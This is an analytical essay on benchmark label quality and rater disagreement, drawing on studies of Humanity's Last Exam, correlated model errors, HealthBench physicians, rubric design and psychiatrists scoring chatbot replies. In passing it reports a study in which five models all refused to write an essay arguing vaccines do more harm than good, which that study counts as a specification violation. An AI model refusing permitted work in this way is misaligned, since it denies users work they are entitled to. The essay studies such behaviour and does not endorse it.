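Selecting questions that models fail can raise a benchmark's error rate before expert review. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 academic questions, accepted only questions that leading models could not answer. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that more than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for expert review. If only 3% of the attempts had a wrong stored answer, models would be marked wrong on nearly all of these, so about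 2,100 would get through. About 16% of the questions that reached the reviewers would then have wrong answers.

The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam could easily miss wrong answers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The figure of nearly 29% comes from FutureHouse, which compared the answers with published research. Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark, later did its own check and put the rate at 18%, so auditors can also disagree about which answers are wrong.

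In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions with subject experts and help from models. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Many of the revisions may have fixed unclear wording or a faulty explanation rather than a wrong answer. But the errors affected scores. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

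These audits concentrated on hard or suspicious material, so ordinary labels may be much better. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used 114 models' results on seven benchmarks to flag items with a suspicious pattern of right and wrong answers. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. A team could therefore have mostly correct labels and still find that most of the items it investigates are mislabelled or subjective.

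Medicine could provide a cleaner test, since a biopsy or scan can sometimes settle a question on which several doctors have already given their opinion. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) provides less direct evidence from an audit of a benchmark of medical calculations. One stored answer probably came from a model that had mistaken albumin for haemoglobin, and another came from code that counted part of a coma score twice. Rerunning that code would have produced the same wrong score, so it would not have exposed the error.

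### Models that make the same mistakes

When models replace human raters, a team can cheaply collect many labels for each item, but how strongly agreement supports a label depends on whether the models make their errors independently. Suppose three models are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, every answer is unanimous but only 70% are right, so the second and third models add no information.

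Real models fall between these extremes, often closer to the bad one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with known answers. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of them, but the vote gave no way to identify which model that was.

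The nine models in Kohli's panel, which together gave about as much information as two independent votes, were also all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. About half of these shared errors came from the models answering "contradiction" too readily.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

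$$FA = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, the share that both accept is 1%. With a correlation of 0.3, that share is 3.7%. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 would lower it to 2.8%, but halving each model's error rate instead would lower it to 1.7%.

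A common remedy is to pair models from different developers, on the theory that they will fail differently. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models, using classifiers that read each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. A team would probably gain more from a more accurate second model than from a less similar one.

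They also found a way to prove some shared errors without an answer key. A team asks each model whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. Exactly one of these claims is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 11% were false. The check misses models that consistently get the comparison backwards.

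Newer models also seem to make the same errors as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, with three language models released more recently than Kohli's. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. "Wrong" here means different from the human label, so some of the shared errors could be mistakes by the human raters.

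The same doubt applies to the agreement between three models in *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), which diagnosed why students went wrong in 100 items from mathematics tutoring dialogues. The models' kappas with one another were 0.76 to 0.78, but their kappas with the answers that two human raters had settled on were only 0.52 to 0.60. The two raters had a kappa of about 0.59 before discussing their differences, so the models matched the final human answers roughly as well as the raters had first matched each other. The models' higher agreement with one another is a sign of similar tendencies rather than greater accuracy.

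### How far agreement predicts correctness

Labels that raters agree on are still right more often than labels they dispute, as Kohli found with the nine-model panel. Liu and colleagues found that human coders also applied a code 12% of the time when only one of the five models applied it, and 63% of the time when all five did. These figures measure agreement with human coders, who can be wrong, but the increase very likely reflects label quality at least partly.

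*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones. Students ran older OpenAI models 50 times on each of a set of hard science and mathematics questions, and Ding compared how often a model gave its most common answer with whether that answer was correct. The correlation was positive in all 12 conditions but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. On most of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs, and that answer was correct 52% of the time, hardly better than its 48% overall. The gap was larger for a smaller model that reasoned step by step, at 72% against 58%. A model agrees with itself more easily than with others, so these figures probably understate how well agreement among a varied panel could predict correctness.

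Disagreement can be a more useful signal than agreement. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three people label texts from 14 political science studies, and the texts that divided the people also tended to divide the models. A team could therefore use disagreement between models to find items that need a closer look. But disagreement catches errors reliably only if the checking model is capable enough. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that disagreement generally identified wrong answers well, but did slightly worse than chance in one test where the checking model was barely more capable than the model it checked.

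Agreement is a reasonable way to rank labels by trustworthiness but a poor way to estimate how many are wrong. It is most reliable when each rater can establish the answer alone, has enough time to do so, and is unlikely to have the same blind spots as the others. It is much less reliable when the raters are similar models, when checking an answer properly takes hours that nobody spent, or when the items are in the dataset because models failed them. Kappa can be equally high in all of these cases. To tell them apart, someone has to recheck a sample of the agreed labels and put more work into each one than the original raters did.

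## How much disagreement can a better rubric remove?

A rubric can remove disagreement only if raters apply it in place of their own opinions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that a team should decide in advance whether it wants raters to do this (prescriptive rating) or to give their own views, as in a survey (descriptive rating).

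Röttger and colleagues compared the two approaches on 200 Twitter posts. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and each person labelled every post as hateful or not hateful.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
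| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no real difference. With the detailed guidelines, the share of disagreeing pairs was 6.3% instead of 27.5%, so they removed more than three-quarters of the disagreement. Prevalence doesn't explain the higher kappa, because the rarer label made up about 17% of the labels in the group with detailed guidelines and about 20% in the other two, judging from the published figures.

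This is good evidence that a rubric can produce agreement even on hate speech, where people's own views differ widely. The raters may have kept their own views, because a rater can find a post hateful and still see that it falls outside the policy.

Suppose two teams each get a kappa of 0.20. One works for a social media company and needs labels that follow the company's content policy. Its raters have either misapplied the guidelines or found them inadequate, and the team has to fix whichever problem it has. The other team wants to know what people find hateful, so a kappa of 0.20 is part of its answer. Stricter guidelines would raise the figure by stopping raters from reporting the opinions the team wants to collect. But this team can't use kappa to measure label quality because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, careless labels and real differences of opinion both lower it.

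Developers usually need prescriptive rating to score a chatbot's safety, because they want to know how often its replies meet a standard. But no one can write guidelines that cover every case. Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, were 300 pages long. Raters use their own judgement in cases the guidelines don't cover.

### Physicians' labels in HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's evaluation of how models answer health questions, includes labels from physicians. For each label, a physician read a conversation, a model's reply and one written criterion, and recorded whether the reply met the criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these labels, from 186 physicians, in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*.

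The data contain 34 criteria and 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. About 94% of cases had exactly two physicians.

Borgohain and Mariathas do not report a kappa for the physicians, but these rates allow a rough estimate. Two physicians who each say "met" 77% of the time would match by chance on 0.77² + 0.23² = 64.6% of cases. They actually matched on about 77.5%, so kappa is (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36. The true kappa is probably slightly higher, because the few cases with three or more physicians had more chances for disagreement. A kappa of 0.36 is far too low to support even tentative conclusions under the stricter convention.

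Borgohain and Mariathas modeled the variation in the labels with one term for the criterion and one for the physician. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variance, because replies meet some criteria more often than others. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for 2.4%. The model left the remaining 81.8% unexplained, which they interpret as noise in how physicians respond to particular cases.

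That interpretation overstates the noise because the model has no term for the individual case. Even when two physicians agree that one reply warns about kidney disease and another doesn't, the model counts the difference between the replies as part of the residual.

The estimated kappa roughly indicates how much of the residual is agreement of this kind. For two interchangeable raters, kappa is approximately the share of label variance they have in common when they judge the same case, here about 36%. The criterion accounts for 15.8 percentage points of that. The other 21 or so must come from differences between replies that both physicians recognised, so about a quarter of the residual isn't noise. That leaves roughly 61% of the total variance for disagreement about particular cases, which is still the largest component and much larger than the part due to differences in how strict physicians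 are.

### Whether the criteria matter

Borgohain and Mariathas also tested how well the criterion predicts whether physicians will disagree on a case. The criterion explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the method. They conclude that better rubrics alone will not raise agreement much.

The criteria explain only 3.9% of the variance in whether two physicians disagree on a case, but they matter more than that figure suggests, because disagreement on a single case is hard to predict even when some criteria cause much more of it than others. Given that physicians disagree on 22.5% of cases, the figure implies that disagreement rates vary across criteria with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Physicians would disagree on about 14% of cases for a criterion one standard deviation better than average, and about 31% for one that is one standard deviation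 worse. If every criterion had the 14% rate, there would be over a third fewer disagreements.

Some of the difference between criteria must come from their subject matter, which a rewrite can't change. The analysis only compares existing criteria. Nobody rewrote a criterion and asked physicians to label the same replies again, which would be a much better test of rewriting. Röttger and colleagues ran that kind of comparison, although on an easier task.

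Replacing the raters would have done little to reduce disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians with unusual labelling patterns, and removing their labels lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. They also found no two medical specialties whose disagreement rates differed significantly.

### Missing facts and unsettled medicine

Information missing from the conversation made a clearer difference. For a subset of 8,526 cases, physicians had already tagged each user's question by the kind of uncertainty it involved, using a separate group process.

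| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Cases on which physicians split | Odds of a split, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Unsettled medicine only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

These tags explained only 3.4% of the variance in disagreement, but that figure is misleading for the same reason as before. If physicians had split on the questions with missing context or unclear wording as rarely as they did on the others, the subset would have had about 31% fewer splits. The real reduction could be smaller, since those questions may also differ in other ways.

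The physicians who disagreed about ibuprofen faced this problem because the user never said whether they had kidney disease. A rubric can't supply that fact, but it can specify what a good reply does without it, such as asking the user. The team could instead add "my kidneys are healthy" to the user's message. Physicians would then probably agree more often, but the evaluation would no longer test whether the chatbot asks. HealthBench tests whether chatbots seek context, and physicians split on 30.0% of those cases, the highest rate among its seven groups of criteria.

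Physicians split no more often on questions where the medicine is unsettled than on ones with no uncertainty, although the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.82 to 1.25, which leaves room for a modest effect. This result is more surprising, because perspectivists would expect experts to disagree most where medical knowledge runs out. Perhaps physicians who favour different treatments can still agree that a reply should acknowledge the mixed evidence, and a criterion may require only that. The tags also came from consensus, so they may miss questions on which physicians disagree about whether the medicine is settled.

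Disagreement was also concentrated on borderline replies. Physicians split on 38.5% of cases where the reply's pass rate was below one half, and on 1.9% of cases where it was above 94%. Part of this is arithmetic, because a reply that passes almost everywhere cannot have many splits. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the effect shrank but remained when they left out each case's own labels. A rewritten criterion can move the boundary between "met" and "not met", but some replies will be close to it wherever it is. For example, if a reply must "warn about longer use", physicians may disagree about whether "don't make a habit of it" is enough.

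No physician labelled the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the remaining disagreement comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. The share could be large. In a study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who re-read a breast biopsy with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. A clearer rubric might not reduce this kind of disagreement, but averaging over more raters would.

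### When experts discuss disputed cases

Letting experts discuss the cases they disagree on is another way to see how much disagreement is removable. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) recruited 36 sleep technologists, who sort recordings of brain activity, eye movements and muscle tone into five stages of sleep. In panels of three, the technologists first labelled 10,349 half-minute segments independently and disagreed on 4,543 (44%).

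The panel members then took turns reviewing the disputed segments. They could see one another's labels and reasons but not identities, because dominant personalities had swayed the discussion in earlier trials. Each new label had to cite at least one rule from the field's guidelines. After three rounds, the panels had resolved 63% of the disputes. The other 1,667 segments, 16% of all segments, remained disputed.

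A better rubric might have prevented fewer than 63% of the disputes, because some technologists had probably overlooked something and others were looking at different displays. Panels disagreed more often when only some members had switched on a filter that changes how the signal looks. But the panels had to use the existing rules, and a new rule might have settled some of the disputes that discussion could not.

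Disputes were most likely to last when panel members disagreed about whether a feature, such as slow-wave activity, was present in the signal. A rule that assigns segments with slow waves to deep sleep doesn't help two experts who disagree about whether a segment has them. They would need a more exact definition of a slow wave, and even then some signals would be borderline.

Discussion also significantly reduced the share of the night that panels labelled as REM sleep, a measure doctors use in diagnosis. Changes for individual recordings ranged from −7.5 to +1.4 percentage points. The technologists trusted the final labels more than their first ones, but the study had no answer key to show whether the final labels were more accurate.

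Schaekermann et al. (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, asked crowd workers to judge whether a sentence expressed a certain relation between a person and a place. On 25 sentences with known answers, workers' labels became more accurate after discussion. Workers who only reconsidered their answers, or who saw others' votes without discussing them, did not improve significantly, though these two groups were small.

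Groups were also less likely to reach agreement when workers blamed a vague definition, contradictory evidence or the subjectivity of the case. Groups that did agree were more likely to be right if workers had blamed the dispute on missing context. A team should therefore use discussion to find and rewrite the rubric's vague terms rather than expect it to compensate for them.

Krippendorff's objection to consensus still applies, but separate panels can test whether other experts would reach the same conclusions. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, five panels of three retina specialists graded the same 499 images of the eye. The grades from panels that resolved their disputes online agreed closely with those from a baseline panel, so at least in this task the consensus did not depend much on which specialists were on the panel.

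Practice at reaching consensus may improve agreement on one judgement but not on another, even when the same people make both. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, a senior specialist settled two graders' differences over eight meetings. Their kappa for disease severity reached about 0.9, but their intraclass correlation for how much of the retina had lost its blood supply was only 0.49.

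### Using disagreement to find gaps in a specification

A developer can also look for faults in written rules by checking where models meant to follow them behave differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, using OpenAI's model specification, a public document on how the company's models should behave. Like a rubric, the specification should lead different readers to the same judgement about a reply.

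Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user wants a board-meeting paragraph that promises a 50% saving on IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered, and an automatic classifier scored how strongly each reply favoured each value. They measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. Three judge models then decided by majority vote whether the replies from five OpenAI models complied with the specification.

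All five models failed to comply with the specification in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those on which they disagreed strongly. The rate rose from 0.7% where they disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five models try different approaches and none complies, the specification may have made compliance impossible. They found, for example, that it requires models both to assume that users mean well and to avoid helping with harm. If a request could come from a researcher or from someone dangerous, both helping and refusing can break a rule.

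Disagreement helped locate possible faults, but most of the strong disagreements did not reveal a rule that no reply could satisfy. In 77% of the scenarios with strong disagreement, some of the OpenAI models complied and others didn't, so the judges had found at least one acceptable reply. In another 17.9%, all five complied in different ways. For instance, when a user asked how to make weapons for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to build a gun, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The specification gave the judges no way to prefer the more helpful replies.

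The failure rates also depend on judges that often disagreed with one another, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.42. If a single judge's objection counts as a failure, the rate in the most divisive scenarios rises from 9.7% to 49.4%.

The judges' disagreements also showed what needed clarifying. One reply gave a parent a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, as the parent had asked. One judge model passed it because it contained no false statements, while another failed it because it counted the omission of established theories as inaccuracy. OpenAI could settle this with one sentence on whether omissions count as inaccuracy. An evaluation team could find similar gaps in a draft rubric by having several models apply it and reading the cases where they disagree, before paying any physicians.

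Agreement between the models did not show that the rules were clear or that the models had followed them. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so a search for disagreements alone would have missed this case. Zhang and colleagues consider the refusals a violation because the specification requires models to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion.

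Clarifying a rule often means taking a side in a disagreement about values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) gives the example of a policy that asks for outputs that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, and making it precise means choosing whose idea of freedom or equality raters will apply. Raters may then give the same labels even if they still disagree about the values.

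Sometimes annotators disagree because of the set of labels, even when the wording is clear enough. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) studied a scheme that sorts sentences in commercial documents by the kind of benefit they promise, such as lower costs or better safety. They broke its three main categories into nine yes-or-no criteria. Annotators applied most of the criteria fairly consistently, and clearer wording might fix the few that caused most of the instability. But nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one. If a sentence promises both lower costs and better safety, no definition will make one of them the only right answer. The team can let raters choose both, or add a rule that safety always takes priority, which would produce agreement by convention.

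### Narrowing the question

The most serious objection to rewriting a rubric until raters agree is that the team may end up asking an easier question. Suppose a careful review finds that 70 of 100 chatbot replies give safe advice and 30 do not. Two physicians judge whether each reply "gives safe advice". Each is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their kappa is only 0.45, so the team replaces the criterion with "mentions a doctor".

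Of the 100 replies, 80 mention a doctor, including 20 of the unsafe ones. The physicians now disagree about only one reply, in which the chatbot suggests "getting it looked at".

| | "Gives safe advice" | "Mentions a doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two physicians | 74.5% | 99% |
| Kappa | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Unsafe replies that a physician catches, out of 30 | About 25 | About 10 |
| Labels that match the careful review | 85% | About 70% |

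Kappa has more than doubled, but the labels are now no more accurate than calling every reply safe. The developer could also get a perfect score by adding "talk to your doctor" to every reply, whatever else the reply recommends.

Defenders of narrow criteria can answer that "mentions a doctor" is just a bad criterion. Several specific questions, like the earlier ones about false statements and kidney disease, would cover much more of what makes the advice safe, and physicians could still answer them consistently. In RubricsTree, narrower criteria brought an automatic judge's judgments closer to those of a panel of human experts. A narrow label is also easier to interpret if the team reports it under its own name rather than as "safety".

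But even a checklist that covers everything in a rule can give different results from asking people to apply the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote simple codes for office clothing, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted any item with a prohibited feature as a violation. Another group saw the code and judged whether each item violated it.

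The checklist produced more violations for all four codes, even though the two methods should logically give the same answer. The difference was up to 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15–20 points for meals and pets. Telling the checklist group what the judgements were about did not remove it. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who know they are judging a violation give borderline items the benefit of the doubt, because a wrong accusation could harm someone.

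The raters were crowd workers judging everyday items, and physicians might behave differently. With safety labels, the bias could be reversed, since approving dangerous advice is the more harmful mistake. Still, a team that replaces an overall judgement with a checklist should expect its pass rate to change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

A team can guard against this by continuing to ask the broad question about a sample of replies. In the example, five physicians could judge whether each of the 100 replies gives safe advice, and the team could compare their majority vote with the new labels. If each physician is 85% accurate and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. The "mentions a doctor" labels would match the majority vote on about 69 replies, while a sixth physician answering the original question would match it on about 83. The comparison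 would show that the criterion is bad despite its kappa of 0.97. If the physicians often split three to two, and more facts about the user would not change their minds, the majority is a weaker standard. In that case, the team has used the checklist to fix one answer to a question on which physicians still disagree, and it should publish their split alongside the score.

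## Telling legitimate disagreement from rater error

A team should publish a disagreement among its physicians only if it reflects what they think of the AI's reply. If the disagreement comes mostly from haste or a misread instruction, readers will mistake rater error for professional opinion. The labels alone rarely show which kind of disagreement it is.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists scored chatbot replies to users with mental health problems and agreed very poorly. Jafari and colleagues make the unusually strong claim that better calibration could not have fixed the disagreement, because the psychiatrists held different clinical philosophies.

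### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and ADHD. They varied how severe each problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered every message. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together discussing the rubric and practising on other examples. Each psychiatrist then worked alone, scoring all 360 replies on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) without knowing which model wrote them.

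Across all the factors, the intraclass correlation was 0.269 for a single rater and 0.525 for the average of the three.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | Alpha | Mean, rater A | Mean, rater B | Mean, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
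| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Raters agreed least on boundaries and disclaimers, meaning whether a reply makes clear what a chatbot can't do and when the user needs a professional.

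The psychiatrists disagreed most on some of the most dangerous topics. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance of the three scores from their mean. Scores of 4, 4 and 3 give 0.44, and scores of 5, 4 and 3 give 0.67. The average was 0.60 for replies about suicidal thoughts, 0.60 for hallucinations, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.26 points, so it could be very small.

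In interviews after the scoring, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Rater A first considered whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly generous to those that couldn't. Rater B wanted replies that would lead people to seek help, and marked down safe ones that were cold or generic. Rater C emphasised cultural context. A chatbot can't know a user's circumstances, so C gave high marks for boundaries only when the reply said outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. Jafari and colleagues regard all three approaches as legitimate and argue that an average of the scores represents none of them.

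### Strictness or opposite opinions

Jafari and colleagues interpret the alpha of −0.203 as disagreement worse than chance, in which the other raters scored low when one scored high. But the intraclass correlation for the same scores is positive, with a 95% interval of 0.051 to 0.123. It would be negative if the psychiatrists had tended to rank the replies in opposite ways.

Alpha can be negative simply because one rater is much stricter than another, which keeps the scores on every reply far apart. This difference also lowers the absolute agreement version of the intraclass correlation, which Jafari and colleagues used, but can't make it negative. Suppose a lenient rater gives four replies 3, 4, 4 and 5, and a strict rater gives them 1, 2, 2 and 3. They rank the replies identically, but the intraclass correlation is 0.25 and alpha is −0.17.

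The other factors fit this explanation too. The two coefficients are furthest apart for boundaries and empathy, where the psychiatrists' average scores differ most, and closest for active listening, where the averages differ least. By a rough calculation from the published figures, differences in the psychiatrists' overall strictness account for about 70% of the variance in boundary scores, and differences between replies account for 9%. Without the differences in strictness, the intraclass correlation for boundaries would be about 0.3, which is still poor.

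Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2 for boundaries. Jafari and colleagues point out that C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A gave a 4. But C gave almost every reply a 2, so we can learn little from the 96% about how the two psychiatrists judged particular replies.

Much of the disagreement about boundaries therefore seems to concern one rule, and a better rubric might have settled it. The rubric requires a "clear role statement" for a 4, which is close to what C wanted. A thought a reply only had to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy, and gave 170 replies a 4. The rubric describes a 2 as a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits none of the five descriptions, so A and C may have used different rules to score it. They would probably agree on whether a reply states that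 it comes from an AI, but they might still disagree about how much that matters, which would be a real difference of opinion.

The harm scores are harder to explain by clinical philosophy. C gave the highest harm scores, so Jafari and colleagues describe C as seeing the replies as more harmful and less therapeutic. But in the published rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so by that scale C considered the replies less harmful than the other two raters did. Either C used the scale backwards, which would be an ordinary rater error, or the researchers misdescribed C's views.

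Jafari and colleagues fairly call their three-rater study an existence proof, because it shows that trained psychiatrists with a shared rubric can disagree enough to change a published result. A team would have reported an average of 3.82 for boundaries if it had hired only rater A, but 2.13 if it had hired only rater C.

But three raters can't show how common each approach is among psychiatrists, or that the approach caused the scores. Only one psychiatrist represented each approach, and another with C's cultural orientation might have been lenient. Missing context, which also divided the physicians in HealthBench, may explain some of the disagreement. B said that raters had to picture the user, and "I might imagine a different person than you do." Each psychiatrist also scored each reply only once, so nobody knows how many scores they would have changed on another day. Jafari and colleagues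 acknowledge this but still conclude that the disagreement is not measurement error, a conclusion that needs other kinds of evidence.

### Asking the same rater again

Researchers can look for error by having raters label the same items twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Consistency is Key* with 16 crowd workers on four language tasks, including spotting offensive posts and judging sentiment. For each task, they chose 50 items that had divided earlier raters and waited two weeks between rounds. On average, raters repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, while two different raters matched 66.7% of the time.

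The raters therefore disagreed with themselves on 25.8% of labels and with one another on 33.3%. If they had no lasting differences and each answered afresh every time, the two rates would be equal. Lasting differences account for the 7.5-point gap, which is less than a quarter of the disagreement between raters. The Arabic speakers who labelled YouTube comments for sexism were much more consistent with themselves, and by the same calculation, lasting differences account for roughly 70% of their disagreement with one another.

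Few researchers collect the data for this comparison. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves. In many of those studies, raters saw the repeated items in the same session, when they could probably remember their first answers.

A rater who changes an answer may have been careless, or the item may be unclear. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that disagreement between raters who each repeat their own answers indicates a subjective item, while raters changing their answers indicates an ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work. To test this, two researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, and their labels were not significantly related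 to the raters' consistency.

Annotators can also give consistent answers out of habit. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) studied how crowd workers label the unstated link between two passages, such as cause or contrast. Two workers seemed to prefer "no relation", but they often chose it when the link was ambiguous or hard to interpret. They could easily repeat that habit in a second round of labelling.

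Self-agreement also needs a correction for chance. If C scored boundaries again by giving a 2 to a random 92% of replies, about 85% of the scores would still match the first round.

### Asking for reasons and checking them

Asking annotators to explain their labels can reveal mistakes that the labels alone don't show. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators judged whether the first sentence in a pair made the second true, false or neither, using 500 pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, the same four people read all the explanations, including their own, without names attached and judged whether each made sense for its label.

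In one pair, the first sentence says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "true", apparently after misreading cents as dollars, and another chose "false". Both later rejected their own explanations, although two of the other three annotators found the explanation for "false" reasonable. The remaining two annotators chose "neither", and everyone accepted their explanations.

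Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who chose it later stands by their own explanation for it. In the newspaper example, both "true" and "false" are errors by this rule. Across the dataset, 129 of 878 labels (15%) were errors. Removing them raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, but the average number of labels per pair fell only from 1.76 to 1.50. Annotators still stood by most of the variation, some of which came from individuals who had chosen more than one label.

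Alpha rose to 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. But this amounts to a majority vote on the reasons, and like other majority votes, it can discard valid minority readings.

The results also show that an unpopular label is often not an error. An earlier study had 100 crowd workers label each of the same pairs. Of the 100 labels with the least support from those workers, only 35 were errors by Weber-Genzel and colleagues' rule, so deleting all 100 would also have removed 65 defensible labels.

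Yung and colleagues found a similar share of errors when they sorted 300 labels by hand. About 35% of the labels matched at least one other worker's. They attributed another 31% to real ambiguity, 15% to the difficulty of the text and 8% to the design of the task. They could find no justification for the remaining 11%, or about one in six of the labels that matched nobody else's. They inferred these causes without asking the workers.

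A quicker check is to ask raters which words led them to their label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) applies this to posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. Most pairs of raters who chose different labels highlighted many of the same words, and some highlighted exactly the same ones. This makes inattention a less likely cause of their disagreement, though they could still have misunderstood the words or the definition of "hateful".

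Raters' reasons are weaker evidence when they give them after labeling. People can invent a convincing explanation for a careless choice and believe it. For this reason, Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected explanations together with the labels. Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists only after they had finished scoring. One planned question was why their ratings differed from the others', which encourages an answer about clinical philosophy even if the real cause was a slip.

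In VariErr's second round, annotators read their colleagues' explanations before judging their own, so some may have deferred to the group and others may have defended a mistake.

### Looking for the same split in new raters

If C was strict because of a cultural orientation to psychiatry, other psychiatrists with that orientation should tend to be strict about the same replies. Mistakes particular to C should not recur across raters in this way. Testing this takes many raters from each group.

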